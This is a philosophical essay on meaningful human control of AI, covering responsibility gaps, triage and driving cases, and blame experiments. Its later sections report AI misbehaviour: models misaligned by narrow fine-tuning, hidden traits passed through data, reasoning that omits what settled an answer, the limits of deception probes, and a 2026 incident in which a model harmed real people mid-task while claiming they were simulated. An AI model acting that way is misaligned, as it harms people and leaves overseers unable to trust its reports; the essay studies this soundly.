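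The tracking condition is easier to meet in another respect, because the machine does not have to recognise anything as a moral reason. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, compare tracking to the way mercury in a thermometer responds to temperature but not to humidity. People can also meet the condition by changing the machine's surroundings. A car that cannot deal safely with cyclists may still track the relevant reasons on a road where cyclists have a separate lane.

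### Whether anyone understands the machine

For Fischer and Ravizza, people make a mechanism their own by seeing, on good evidence, that their choices affect the world and that others may fairly blame or praise them for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turn this into the tracing condition. At least one person who helps to design, program, operate or deploy the system must meet both of these requirements:

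- The person understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have.
- The person understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects.

They introduce the tracing condition with the case of a drunk driver, which illustrates the older tracing principle. Despite the similar name, that principle is a different idea, which people use to find an earlier act to blame. The tracing condition concerns what somebody understands, and a system can meet it when nothing has gone wrong.

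A system can fail the tracing condition even when someone is to blame for the harm it causes. Suppose the only engineers who understood the triage program have left the vendor and destroyed their notes. The hospital's managers know this and keep using the program. Nobody is now in a position to understand what it can do, but if a patient dies, the managers may well be to blame for continuing to use it.

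The reverse can also happen. Suppose an engineer understands the program perfectly and knows that people will blame her if it fails. She argues against releasing it, but her employer overrules her. The system meets the tracing condition because of her, but none of her earlier choices would make her blameworthy if it killed someone.

Replacing the older principle makes sense if the aim is to design safer systems. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want to prevent harm as well as find someone to blame afterwards. A person who understands a machine and expects to answer for it has a motive to step in. Designers can learn little from the older principle about whom they need to train.

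The tracing condition is less convincing as a version of mechanism ownership. The overruled engineer understands the program and expects blame for it, but she rejects it, so it is odd to say that she has made it her own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say in their explanation that someone must endorse the system as well as understand it, but their statement of the condition leaves endorsement out. If they added it, the engineer would no longer meet the condition, and the condition would be closer to mechanism ownership.

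### Programmers who know and commanders who care

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a weapon whose programmers know its limits well but do not feel responsible for how anyone uses it, because they assume military commanders will make the moral decisions. The commanders accept that responsibility, but they have had too little training and overestimate what the weapon can do.

| | Knows the weapon's limits | Feels responsible for its use |
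|---|---|---|
| Programmers | Yes | No |
| Commanders | No | Yes |

The tracing condition requires one person to have both parts, but here they are split between the two groups. The weapon is therefore not under meaningful human control, even though nobody intends to misuse it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think there is arguably a responsibility gap.

This verdict fits badly with the wording of the condition, which a person can meet by being "in a position to understand" that others may hold them to account. The programmers are surely in that position, since they know that the weapon can hit the wrong people and could easily work out that they might be blamed for keeping quiet. If being able to understand is enough, they meet the condition and there is no gap. The verdict holds if they must actually feel responsible.

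The better choice depends on whether the condition is meant to prevent accidents or to assign blame. Preventing an accident requires somebody to realise beforehand that it is their job to speak up, whereas somebody can often be blamed afterwards if they merely should have realised this.

Giving the commanders the knowledge they lack would be hard. Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, lists what a general would have to consider before using an autonomous weapon, including how accurate the weapon is, whether civilians might be present, whether the staff could switch it off at once, and whether the enemy could take over its software.

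Van den Hoven argued in earlier work that operators must check in advance whether a system will let them do what they ought to do. Modern airliners have a system that steers them away from other aircraft, and pilots may sometimes need to override it. A pilot who never finds out how to override it may be to blame for a later collision. But pilots also rely on engineers and inspectors, so the designers have a duty to make such checks possible. For example, a nurse who uses a triage program cannot learn where it fails if the vendor keeps its test results secret.

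### Control without ownership, and for bad ends

Neither condition is about ownership. If the hospital sold its servers and rented them back, the rankings would still respond to the same reasons, and the same people would still understand the program. An investor who bought the vendor would acquire the copyright without learning how the program works. Owners matter only if the system ought to respond to their reasons or if they understand it.

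Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set only one explicit limit on whose reasons a system may track, which is that the reasons must be human. They could come from designers or lawmakers rather than from the person using the machine. A self-driving car that stays within the speed limit when an impatient passenger wants to go faster can still be under meaningful human control.

The two conditions do not guarantee good behaviour either. Suppose a commander knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war but uses it in an unlawful attack to give her side an advantage. The weapon does what she wants, and she understands both its limits and her own responsibility. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that the weapon is under meaningful human control and that she is plainly to blame.

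That is the right verdict about the commander, but it is hard to reconcile with the tracking condition. The condition refers to the moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, and the most relevant is surely that the attack is unlawful. The weapon does not respond to that reason.

### Whose reasons count

The difficulty arises because "reason" has two meanings. A motivating reason is what someone acts on, such as the commander's desire for an advantage. A normative reason is a consideration that actually counts for or against an act, such as the fact that it would kill civilians. Herman Veluwenkamp argued in 2022 that machines should track normative reasons, a proposal that Kozlovski examines.

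Veluwenkamp appeals to what reasons-responsiveness means for people. A man with an irresistible addiction has a motivating reason to take the drug, which is that he wants it, and he acts on that reason. He lacks control because he cannot act on the good reasons to stop. If machines must likewise respond to good reasons, the weapon in the unlawful attack fails the tracking condition. The commander is still to blame, so on this reading blame does not require tracking.

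Veluwenkamp also doubts that tracking can identify who is responsible. Classical utilitarians think everyone has the same moral reason, which is to produce as much happiness as possible. If they are right, a car that responds to the driver's normative reasons also responds to the designer's, and we can't tell from its behaviour which of them is responsible. He favours using the tracing condition to determine who is responsible and the tracking condition only to judge how the machine behaves. This avoids the problem, but it makes tracking a standard of good conduct more than a form of human control.

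Mecacci and Santoni De Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, sort reasons by how closely they relate to what the machine does. Kozlovski describes their example of Lucy, who is on her way home in a self-driving car and wants to take the wheel. That wish is a proximal reason, close to the car's next movement. Her plan to get home safely is more distal. The car follows a simple rule:

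1. Set aside any proximal reason that clashes with a more distal one.
2. Act on the most proximal of the reasons that are left.

The car lets Lucy drive. A few minutes later she fails to slow down for an obstruction, and the car takes back control, because her driving now conflicts with her plan to arrive safely.

The rule works well because Lucy's distal reason is good. If she had set out to ram a neighbour's car and then felt a sudden urge to brake, the rule would put the plan ahead of the urge. Mecacci and Santoni De Sio can answer that the car should also respond to other people's reasons, as expressed in law and morality. But they say that reasonable people may disagree about which of these reasons a particular car should follow, so the scale cannot settle that.

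Kozlovski thinks that tracking only normative reasons would also be a mistake. Suppose a gambling addict tells his car to take him to a casino, where he will lose the money for his child's education. The decision is terrible, but it is doubtful that the car should refuse. Veluwenkamp could reply that the man's right to make his own choices is a normative reason for the car to obey.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues propose a more practical solution. Makers of self-driving cars already specify the roads and weather in which a car can operate, and the proposal would add a statement of what the car should and should not do in those conditions. The statement could forbid driving across lawns except in an emergency and rule out any judgement about a passenger's destination. People would still have to agree on the statement, but they could argue about it before the car was on the road.

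### When good reasons support more than one choice

Kozlovski's main objection is that reasons often fail to settle what to do. He borrows an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, in which someone must choose between a career in law and one as a clarinettist. Neither career has to be better than the other, and the two do not have to be equally good, since a slightly higher salary for lawyers might leave the choice just as hard.

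A commander facing a mutiny over unpaid wages has a similar problem. He could negotiate or punish, and must weigh justice against speed and deterrence against reconciliation. An engineer could give each consideration a number and calculate an answer, but Kozlovski thinks this would be absurd because no single unit can measure them all. The rule in Lucy's car only works if a machine can rank the competing reasons, so it can't settle cases where the reasons have no ranking.

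Kozlovski also sees a problem for the tracing condition. Suppose a program recommends giving a donated organ to one patient rather than another, and there are good reasons for either choice. The doctor has to answer for the decision. If the only reason the program gives is the first patient's age, she still cannot say why that patient should come before the other, who may have young children. Some writers think programs should make no recommendation in such cases. Kozlovski points out that if such cases are common, the programs would be of little use.

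The objection seems stronger against the tracing condition than against the tracking condition. Suppose one waiting patient is in severe pain but stable, while another is comfortable but has a small risk of sudden collapse, and good nurses could treat either first. A program could rank either patient first without going against the nurses' reasons, provided that it would change the order if one patient got worse. Tracking requires the machine to avoid choices that the reasons rule out, so there need not be a single best choice. But someone still has to explain the choice to the patient who waits. To do that honestly, the nurse needs to know that the reasons allowed either choice and how the program chose.

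### What the control is for

Davidovic (2023), in *On the purpose of meaningful human control of AI*, argues that people who call for such control often don't say what they want it for. They may want safety, dignity or responsibility, and she thinks they must state their purpose before deciding how to organise the control. For example, an automatic brake may make a road safer without any human decision. But someone who thinks a machine should never decide whether a person lives or dies will want a human to make that decision, even if the machine would make fewer mistakes.

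Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven aim to avoid unreasonable risks and keep people responsible. These aims can conflict. If nurses had to approve every ranking, someone would always be answerable for it, but tired nurses might wrongly overrule the program and harm more patients. The two conditions do not specify how much safety is worth giving up to keep people responsible.

*The many meanings of meaningful human control*, published by CASSIS, a research centre at the University of Bonn, summarises an article in which Scott Robbins examines the phrase word by word. Robbins asks, among other things, which people need control and what they are supposed to control, which could be the training data, the inputs or the outputs. In the triage case, the vendor controls the training data, the managers control the threshold, and the nurse can act on the output or ignore it. Saying that "the hospital"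 has meaningful control over the program therefore leaves unclear who controls which part of it.

### What Tesla drivers told interviewers

Tesla sells driver-assistance software that steers, brakes and accelerates while a human supervises. According to TechSpot, its Full Self-Driving software is still in this category, and the person behind the wheel is responsible at all times. *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta*, by Nordhoff, Lee and colleagues, reports interviews with 103 people who used Autopilot, an older system mainly for highways, or an early version of Full Self-Driving. In *Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems*, Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2025) later searched the 99 interviews that were not in German for evidence about the two conditions.

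To assess tracking, they checked whether drivers described each of four safety features as working the way Tesla says it should, and whether drivers trusted it or felt safe with it. For blind-spot monitoring and lane keeping, more than 80% of the mentions were positive on both counts. Reports on emergency braking and collision warnings were mixed. One driver said that the car had braked for a vehicle he had not seen, while others complained that it braked for no reason. Sometimes a feature worked as designed and still alarmed the driver, as when a car stayed in its lane but passed very close to parked vehicles.

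To assess tracing, Suryana and colleagues looked at whether drivers followed Tesla's instructions and accepted responsibility. Thirty-nine drivers said they kept both hands on the wheel, and 13 said they kept one hand on it. Nineteen explicitly agreed that they had to stay in control and were responsible. But several admitted to paying less attention on highways, and some rested just enough weight on the wheel for its sensor to detect. Drivers tended to be more alert with the newer software, which they trusted less.

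Suryana and colleagues conclude that neither system fully meets the two conditions. The interviews are limited as evidence because Nordhoff and colleagues did not design them to study meaningful human control and found most participants through online groups for Tesla enthusiasts. The analysis of tracking also covers only what drivers and the manufacturer expected, so a pedestrian's interest in crossing safely counts only if a driver or the manufacturer shares it.

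The result about tracing has a more basic problem. Suryana and colleagues assessed the drivers because Tesla makes them responsible, but the tracing condition requires only one suitable person anywhere in the design or use of the system. A well-informed Tesla engineer who expected to be held to account could meet it even if every driver were asleep. This suggests that the condition is too weak as stated, because understanding a car does not help much unless the person who understands it can also act in time.

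In a proposition accompanying his dissertation, *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, Suryana (2026) says that human operators will keep feeling responsible only if they always see the situation as potentially hazardous. If he is right, every improvement that makes a car feel safer also makes it harder to keep the driver involved.

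### Whom people blame

*In the loop, out of sync* (2026) reports two experiments on a case very like the hospital's. Participants read about a triage system called Astra that mistakenly gives a patient low priority, and the patient dies. They then rated the responsibility of Astra, the nurse who operated it, the IT staff who designed it, and the hospital board that commissioned it.

The first experiment had 260 participants and varied only how much control the nurse had over Astra. In one version she had to approve each of Astra's decisions, which engineers call being "in the loop". In another she was "on the loop" and could step in when necessary. In the last she was "out of the loop" and had no control once the system was running.

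Ratings were almost the same whether the nurse was in the loop or on it. Putting her out of the loop changed her own rating by more than 1.39 standard deviations, a very large effect, and the ratings of the IT staff and the board by more than 0.73. Astra's rating stayed about the same throughout. The participants seem to have cared mainly about whether the nurse could intervene at all, and less about the distinction regulators and scholars often draw between approving decisions and supervising them.

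The second experiment, with 520 participants, used the same three positions and also varied whether the system met the tracking and tracing conditions or violated both. Violating them shifted blame towards the IT staff and the board but had no detectable effect on the nurse's or Astra's rating.

The shift was real but small. The two conditions accounted for about 2% of the variation in the ratings of the IT staff and about 3% for the board, after allowing for the nurse's position. Because the experiment changed both conditions together, it cannot separate their effects.

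Participants blamed the people above the nurse more but, troublingly, did not blame her any less. If a system does not respond to the right reasons and nobody properly understands it, the person using it should often have an excuse. The participants' judgements do not settle who was to blame, but they suggest what a real nurse could expect from the public.

### People who are in charge but not in control

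On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with a safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept changing its classification of her, and its designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber had also disabled the car's built-in Volvo emergency braking for whenever Uber's own system was driving. Vasquez had been looking at her phone and looked up about a second before the crash.

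The board named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about the complacency that sets in when a machine usually works. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years' probation.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when a system they had limited control over fails, and so protects the reputation of the technology. The name comes from the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the passengers. Researchers in Delft have since taken up the phrase, and TU Delft's *Ensuring that humans don't become a machine's moral crumple zone* (2023) announced their handbook on meaningful human control.

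Vasquez is only a partial example, because she could have watched the road and it was her job to do so. But Uber gave her a task that people do badly, watching a machine for hours in case it made a rare mistake. Kozlovski argues that a company cannot meet the tracing condition just by naming the safety driver as the responsible person. The driver must also be trained and mentally prepared for the role, and the system must allow her to act on her responsibility. Vasquez can be partly to blame for not watching while Uber is to blame for relying on her to do so.

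*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) describes an online experiment that created a clearer case. Its 274 participants watched ten videos of a self-flying delivery drone getting into trouble, filmed from the drone. After each video, the screen showed six possible actions, and participants had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. For some participants, a simulated AI system had greyed out all but four, two or one of the actions as unsafe. A safe action was available on every flight except the last, when every action led to a crash.

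In a study by Faas and colleagues, participants with only one available action felt less responsible for a drone crash than those with two or six, who felt about equally responsible. Participants with one action also felt that they had known less and contributed less to the result. They could reject the action, but hardly anyone did. The researchers call this a pseudo-choice because rejecting every action could not save the drone.

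The groups' different experiences may explain part of the result. For participants with one action available, nearly all of the first nine flights ended safely. The other participants had crashed drones through their own mistakes and had more reason to feel responsible. The paper's abstract says that participants in all groups held the AI system equally responsible, but its results section reports a difference between those with one action and those with six.

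Limiting people's options made their decisions more accurate only when it left them with a single action, so the AI system improved safety only when the human had nothing to decide. Faas and colleagues question whether the law should require a human overseer in such cases. The overseer adds little to safety but can still be blamed if something goes wrong.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues would address this by matching a person's responsibility to that person's ability and authority to control the system. Someone who understands a machine but cannot stop it would then no longer be enough, as they could be under the tracing condition. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) makes a related distinction between advisory reviews and effective gates for AI systems that write software. The system can still carry out a change that a person rejects in an advisory review, whereas a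 rejection at an effective gate stops it. A triage nurse has only an advisory role if clicking "disagree" adds a note to the patient's record but does not change the list.

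## Whose decision it is when someone controls the machine but not its reasoning

The hospital's managers could have the "disagree" button rewired so that it changes the list, and they can shut down the triage program at any time. Neither power lets them influence how much a patient's age counts towards the ranking. They control the machine but not its reasoning, and it is unclear whether that is enough to make its decisions theirs.

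### Five things a person can control

Someone who "controls" a machine may control any of at least five things. In the triage case, different people control them.

| What someone controls | Who controls it in the triage case | What that person can do |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware and power supply | The hospital's technicians | Switch the program off or move it to another server |
| Permissions and data | The managers | Choose the data feeds and decide what a ranking can set off |
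| Learned parameters | The vendor's engineers | Retrain the program |
| Instructions | The managers | Set the threshold |
| Considerations the program weighs | Possibly nobody | Make pain count for more, or poverty for nothing |

The learned parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. The considerations are the features of a case that affect the result, together with how much each one counts. The triage program takes only a number as an instruction, whereas people instruct a language model in ordinary sentences.

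A thief who steals the server that runs a patient-ranking program gets the hardware and a copy of the parameters, but does not learn why one patient ranks above another. A patient who discovers that a fast pulse moves people up the list can run up the stairs before he checks in. He influences the ranking through a factor the program uses, although he has no authority over any part of the program.

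The philosopher Daniel Dennett described three "stances" for predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, we use the laws of physics and what the thing is made of. From the design stance, we assume that it works as its designer intended, so we expect an alarm clock to ring at the time we set without knowing what is inside. From the intentional stance, we treat it as an agent with beliefs and desires and expect it to act rationally on them. One of Dennett's examples is a chess computer. Nobody could predict its next move from its voltages, but a good player can often do so by assuming that it wants to win.

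These stances help relate the five kinds of control. A technician who cuts the power needs only the physical stance. Managers who choose the data feeds rely on the design stance, because they expect the program to use a pulse reading as the manual describes. Someone who writes instructions for a language model takes the intentional stance and expects the output to fit what the instructions mean. The learned parameters are harder to place. Physically they are charges in memory chips, and engineers know how training adjusts them, but nobody designed the individual values or specified what each one is for.

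### The argument from physical configuration

Dennett's stances are different ways of describing the same machine. This suggests an argument that whoever controls the hardware controls everything else:

1. The program's physical state, together with its inputs, fixes how it reasons.
2. Someone with complete control of the hardware can put the program into any physical state.
3. So that person controls how the program reasons.

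It is hard to deny that a computer's physical state and inputs determine what it does, and a technician with the right equipment could, in principle, set every bit in its memory. But this gives the technician control over the computer's decisions only if someone who controls one thing also controls everything it determines.

Suppose a surgeon can alter any neuron in a patient's brain, and the state of the neurons determines what the patient thinks. The patient is deciding whether to forgive her brother. Some alterations would lead her to forgive him and others would lead her to refuse, but the surgeon does not know which are which. If the surgeon makes one and the patient forgives her brother, the surgeon has caused the forgiveness without deciding on it.

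Anyone can turn the dials of a combination lock to any position. But a safe with three dials of a hundred positions each has a million possible combinations, and a burglar who does not know the right one can open it only by luck or by trying a great many. Kalman's definition of controllability leaves out this kind of knowledge. It requires only that a suitable series of inputs exist, not that anyone know what it is.

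A defender of the argument could reply that the surgeon has the power to make her patient forgive but doesn't know how to use it. In that sense, someone who speaks no Finnish has the power to say anything in Finnish. This kind of power does not let the surgeon steer the patient's thoughts, because she cannot choose an alteration knowing that it will lead to forgiveness.

The surgeon could gain control of the decision without understanding the brain if she had a reliable list of which alteration led to which thought. Her control over the neurons would then give her control over the thoughts. In the same way, people who know nothing about wiring can control a light because they know which way to press the switch. Without such knowledge, controlling a state does not give someone control over what that state determines.

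The surgeon could also work by trial and error, making a small change, asking the patient what she now thinks, and keeping the change if the answer is closer to forgiveness. Engineers train neural networks in roughly this way. They score the network's outputs, and software adjusts the parameters to improve the score, though nobody knows what most of the parameters do. This gives the engineers control over whatever they score. But a surgeon who checks only whether her patient says "I forgive him" might produce someone who forgives everybody for everything, or someone who has only learned to say the words.

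### Training for one thing and getting another

Jan Betley and colleagues described a case of this kind in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They further trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws that the user had not asked for. The retrained model wrote insecure code, as expected. But it also gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, and sometimes said that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers.

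In a control experiment, the users in the examples said they needed insecure code for a computer security class. The model learned to write flawed code, but its other answers stayed normal. So the broad change seems to have depended on the apparent reason for the code as well as the code itself.

Later studies have found the effect with other subjects. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compares three models, one trained narrowly on medicine, one on finance and one on sport. Each model answered each of 168 questions outside its subject eight times. The share of misaligned answers was 26.8% for the medical model, 34.5% for the financial model and 27.3% for the sports model.

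The effect varies by question. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report average harmlessness scores from 73 to 99. They could partly predict which questions would go badly, because a model's internal activity before the narrow training accounted for 20% to 50% of the variation in its scores afterwards. They also trained models on real answers to chemistry questions from a public website. Training on the most downvoted answers did more damage, but even the highest-rated answers caused some broad misalignment.

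There is reason to be cautious about these percentages. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, trained a small model on harmless but odd material. It gave misaligned answers 5.88% of the time after training on unpopular tastes in art and design, and 4.52% of the time after training on toilet humour. Rescoring the same answers could move the measured rate from 3.7% to 12.9%, depending on which model judged them and how the researchers treated borderline scores. Part of the effect may be damage that any unusual training does to a model's earlier safety training. The studies used different models and judges, so we can't just subtract 5% from the other results.

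Carefully controlling the training data does not solve the problem either. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes an experiment in which a misaligned model produced only sequences of numbers. The researchers removed every sequence that contained a number with bad associations, such as 666 or 911, but another model trained on the rest could still become misaligned.

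In all these experiments, the people doing the training fully controlled the parameters and chose every example, but they did not choose most of what changed. If the vendor's engineers retrained the triage program to catch more heart attacks and unknowingly changed how it ranked children with asthma, only the first change would be their decision.

### When a decision expresses someone's judgement

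Suppose the surgeon does know which alteration leads to which thought. She makes her patient forgive the brother because she believes family peace matters more than an old insult. The forgiveness then expresses the surgeon's judgement of what matters. It would not if she had altered the same neurons by accident. So who owns a decision depends on why someone used their control, as well as how much they had.

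This fits Gary Watson's view that an act is attributable to people when it expresses their values. In a passage Kozlovski quotes, Watson says that adopting an end is already a way of taking responsibility, because people who stand for something must be prepared to answer for it.

Zeiser applies this idea to software that helps people decide. His recruiter, Susan, wants a balance of men and women and looks for a good work ethic, but she is wary of workaholics. Sometimes she puts team spirit or a special skill first. If she reads every application herself, her choice reflects these values. If she follows her software's recommendation without knowing what it favoured, the choice may reflect values she has never considered. Zeiser says there is an attributability gap when two things are true:

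- The software presupposes values that significantly influence the decision.
- The person using it has not endorsed those values as her own.

The gap exists whether the software chooses an excellent candidate or a bad one. Susan might even be to blame for a bad choice, but either choice would be less hers than one she had made herself. Zeiser adds that Susan must have some insight into what the software values, and that a coincidental match with her own values is not enough.

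That last requirement may be too strict. Zeiser compares his view with Robin Zheng's work on unconscious bias, which distinguishes people who would endorse their bias if they knew about it from people who would not. By that test, Susan could own a decision if she would accept the values behind it once she knew them. Experienced doctors also weigh symptoms in ways they learned from their teachers and could not put into words, and we still treat their diagnoses as their own. However, a doctor's habits are part of her own thinking, whereas Susan's software might have reached its recommendation before she opened the file.

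One remedy is to show users which values influence a program's output so that they can accept or reject them. This is difficult even with good technical explanations. A heat map can show which part of a medical image affected the output, but not whether it was reasonable to rely on that part. Zeiser also describes a program that recommends breast cancer treatments by predicting what other physicians would choose. Each physician may have had good reasons, but users see only a score, so they cannot tell what makes a treatment good.

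Another remedy is to let users adjust the values. Rosalind McDougall has proposed this for medical software, so that a patient who cares more about comfort than a longer life can get advice that fits. Zeiser thinks it works best when people state or select their preferences. If the software infers them from past behaviour, users may again fail to recognise what is driving the result.

Designers could also limit a program to describing the facts. A program may report that a mole is probably cancerous and leave the doctor and patient to decide whether to remove it, watch it or leave it alone. This gives the doctor and patient more of the decision, but descriptions depend on values too. Someone had to decide which cases to collect and how many missed cancers to accept for each false alarm. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found in 2018 that commercial programs for classifying faces by gender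 made the most mistakes with darker-skinned women. Unrepresentative training photographs were probably a large part of the reason.

Nobody can check every value judgement behind the information they use. Doctors, for example, rely on drug trials whose designers decided what counted as an improvement. Zeiser therefore suggests that attributability comes in degrees. The more a person understands and shares the values in a tool, the more the decision is hers. On this view, a nurse owns more of her decision if she knows that the triage program looks only for danger of death, and agrees with that priority, than if she knows only that patients it ranks near the top go first.

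### Why a decider may need the system's reasons

In *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) start from a concern with blame and reach a similar conclusion. They point out that people may know what they are doing under one description but not another. Herbert, the personnel executive who trusted an accredited but biased program, knew he was rejecting April but not that he was discriminating against her.

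An explanation could change this. Suppose it showed that the program lowered April's score because of her university, hobbies and postcode. Herbert might recognise a historically Black university and a mainly Black neighbourhood. He would then be in a position to know that following the recommendation might be discriminatory.

Baum and colleagues also describe a case in which Herbert and the program disagree. Herbert puts April among his top three candidates because she has good grades from Yale, relevant experience, a foreign language and work experience abroad. The program leaves her out of its top three. It may be biased, or it may have detected that people with these qualifications soon leave for better jobs. Without an explanation, Herbert can't tell which. Baum and colleagues think that choosing between his own judgment and the program's would then be arbitrary, and that he would not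 be directly responsible for the choice.

They argue that the program's advice is pointless if it agrees with Herbert, but that if it disagrees and his own reasons are not conclusive, the advice weakens his understanding of what he is doing. He therefore needs the program's reasons in exactly the cases where its advice could improve his decision.

This overstates the problem, because agreement can reasonably make Herbert more confident, and past results can settle some disagreements. Suppose Herbert and the program each judged whether the same 100 candidates were suitable, and Herbert was right about 70 and the program about 80. However often they disagreed, the program was right in ten more of those cases than Herbert, so following it would not be arbitrary. Baum and colleagues accept that a track record can help, but reply that the two records may be equally good and that it is often hard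 to know whether a company hired the best person.

Even if the program had a perfect track record, Herbert would not own the decision in Zeiser's sense. He could justify trusting the program, and he might be fully accountable for doing so, but the rejection would still not express any judgement he had made about April.

### A coin, an adviser and a delegate

The triage nurse's reliance on the program can be compared with more familiar ways of letting something else settle a question.

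Suppose a nurse has one free bed and two patients whose needs seem equal, so she tosses a coin. The decision to leave the matter to chance is hers, and she made it because she judged that neither patient had the stronger claim. But no one judged that the patient who won should go first. She can defend the toss without defending the result, because the toss favoured neither patient. A program that ranks patients may systematically favour some of them, so the nurse cannot treat its ranking as neutral.

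Now suppose the nurse asks a senior doctor which patient to treat and does whatever he says. The choice expresses the doctor's judgement, while she has judged only that he is worth following. Like the doctor, the program has a good record and influences the result. But the doctor can explain his choice, and she can make it her own by listening to his reasons and agreeing with them. She cannot do this with the program if it gives no reasons.

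Finally, suppose a manager tells the nurse to treat children before adults whenever their needs are equal. When she follows this rule, the order in which she treats patients reflects the manager's view about children, even if she disagrees with it. If the rule doesn't cover a case and she uses her own judgement, the decision is hers. The hospital's threshold works like such a rule. The managers own the policy of treating fewer patients as urgent, but not every feature of the scores the threshold is applied to.

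### Whether choosing to rely is enough

Critics of this account could say that a person who chooses to rely on a process makes its results her own. A manager who selects a triage program has made a judgement about thousands of patients, which may be more thoughtful than a tired nurse's judgement about one. Everybody relies on judgements they have not examined, as doctors do with drug trials. It also seems too convenient for a manager to say, after a death, that the decision belonged to the software she bought.

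The manager's excuse fails, but a critic can reject it without claiming that the decision was the manager's. The manager can be to blame for choosing the program carelessly or ignoring warnings even if its ranking never expressed her judgement. The point about choosing for thousands of patients is a stronger reason to call the decision hers. If she picked the program because it puts danger of death ahead of pain, she owns that priority, and it is partly her decision that a man with a broken wrist waits four hours.

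But the ranking expresses her values only where she knew what the program did and accepted it. If the program also marks down poor patients without her knowledge, that part of the ranking does not. Suppose she later learns of this and leaves the program unchanged because correcting it would be expensive. She has no more control over the machine than before, but she now knows what it does, so the lower ranking of poor patients expresses her judgement that fairness to them is not worth the cost.

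Baum and colleagues doubt that the people who choose a system can usually be responsible for a particular result. Many people contribute to a complex system, unusual combinations of facts may produce results none of them could foresee, and the system may be the best available. In such cases, they prefer to have a person who can assess each recommendation. They make exceptions for extreme time pressure and low stakes, such as recommending a film.

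### How much of a machine's reasoning people can find out

Baum and colleagues' proposal depends on finding out what the machine's reasons are. They use "reason" to mean information that played a certain part in producing the output, so a program can have reasons without being aware of them. A nurse can read a simple points system's reasons off a card, but researchers have to look for a large neural network's reasons in its internal activity or ask it to explain its output.

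One way to look inside a model is with a probe, a small classifier trained to detect something, such as deception, from the model's internal activity. Gupta and colleagues warn that probes may respond to things that often accompany deception, such as a villain in a story or talk of high stakes. Some probe builders acknowledge that their probes can detect the topic of deception instead of deception itself. Gupta and colleagues also cite work showing that different internal mechanisms can produce identical behaviour, and that some methods find plausible-looking explanations even in random networks.

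Other results are more encouraging. Zhang and colleagues describe OpenAI research that looked for patterns of internal activity corresponding to different "personas" and examined which ones grew stronger after narrow training. They caution that such explanations may describe correlations more than mechanisms. Their own predictions of where misalignment would appear show that internal activity contains useful information before anything goes wrong. But Herbert could not use a prediction that accounts for at most half the variation to find out why the program rejected April.

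Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning can be sensible and still leave out a consideration that settled the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic slipped hints about the answer into questions and looked at cases where a model had used the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%, though both models are now old.

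In July 2026, during a security test at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 acted against real people who had no part in the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation in simulations. The model often went ahead even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that doing so would harm real people. It also often reasoned that the people were part of the simulation and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

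In Fischer and Ravizza's terms, this looks like receptivity to a moral reason without reactivity to it. Smokers who agree that they should stop but keep smoking show the same pattern. However, the model's answer to a direct question may come from a different process from the one that guides its work on a long task, so the answer may not show that it recognised the reason while it was acting. Either way, an organisation that gets good answers when it asks a model what it considers harmful still does not know what the model will weigh when it acts.

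### Shaping a machine by giving it reasons

If training for narrow behaviour has unexpected effects, a developer might instead try to shape the considerations behind a model's behaviour. Anthropic used to train its Claude models on a list of principles, such as choosing the least racist or sexist response. Nolan (2026) reported in January that the company was changing its approach so that Claude would learn why it should behave in certain ways.

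Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) set out those reasons in *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic uses in training and addresses mainly to Claude. They keep a few absolute prohibitions but generally prefer good judgement to rules, because rules cannot cover every situation. They also worry that a model might learn the wrong lesson from a rule. If Claude had to recommend professional help in every emotional conversation, even when this did the person no good, it might come to care more about protecting itself than about helping people.

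Betley and colleagues' control experiment gives this worry some support, since the apparent reason for writing insecure code affected what else the model learned. The experiment does not show that explaining good values at length will produce them in a model. Askell and colleagues say that training is imperfect and that Claude may not always behave as the document describes. This is one reason they ask Claude to prioritize not undermining human oversight for now, so that people can notice and correct any wrong values it has learned.

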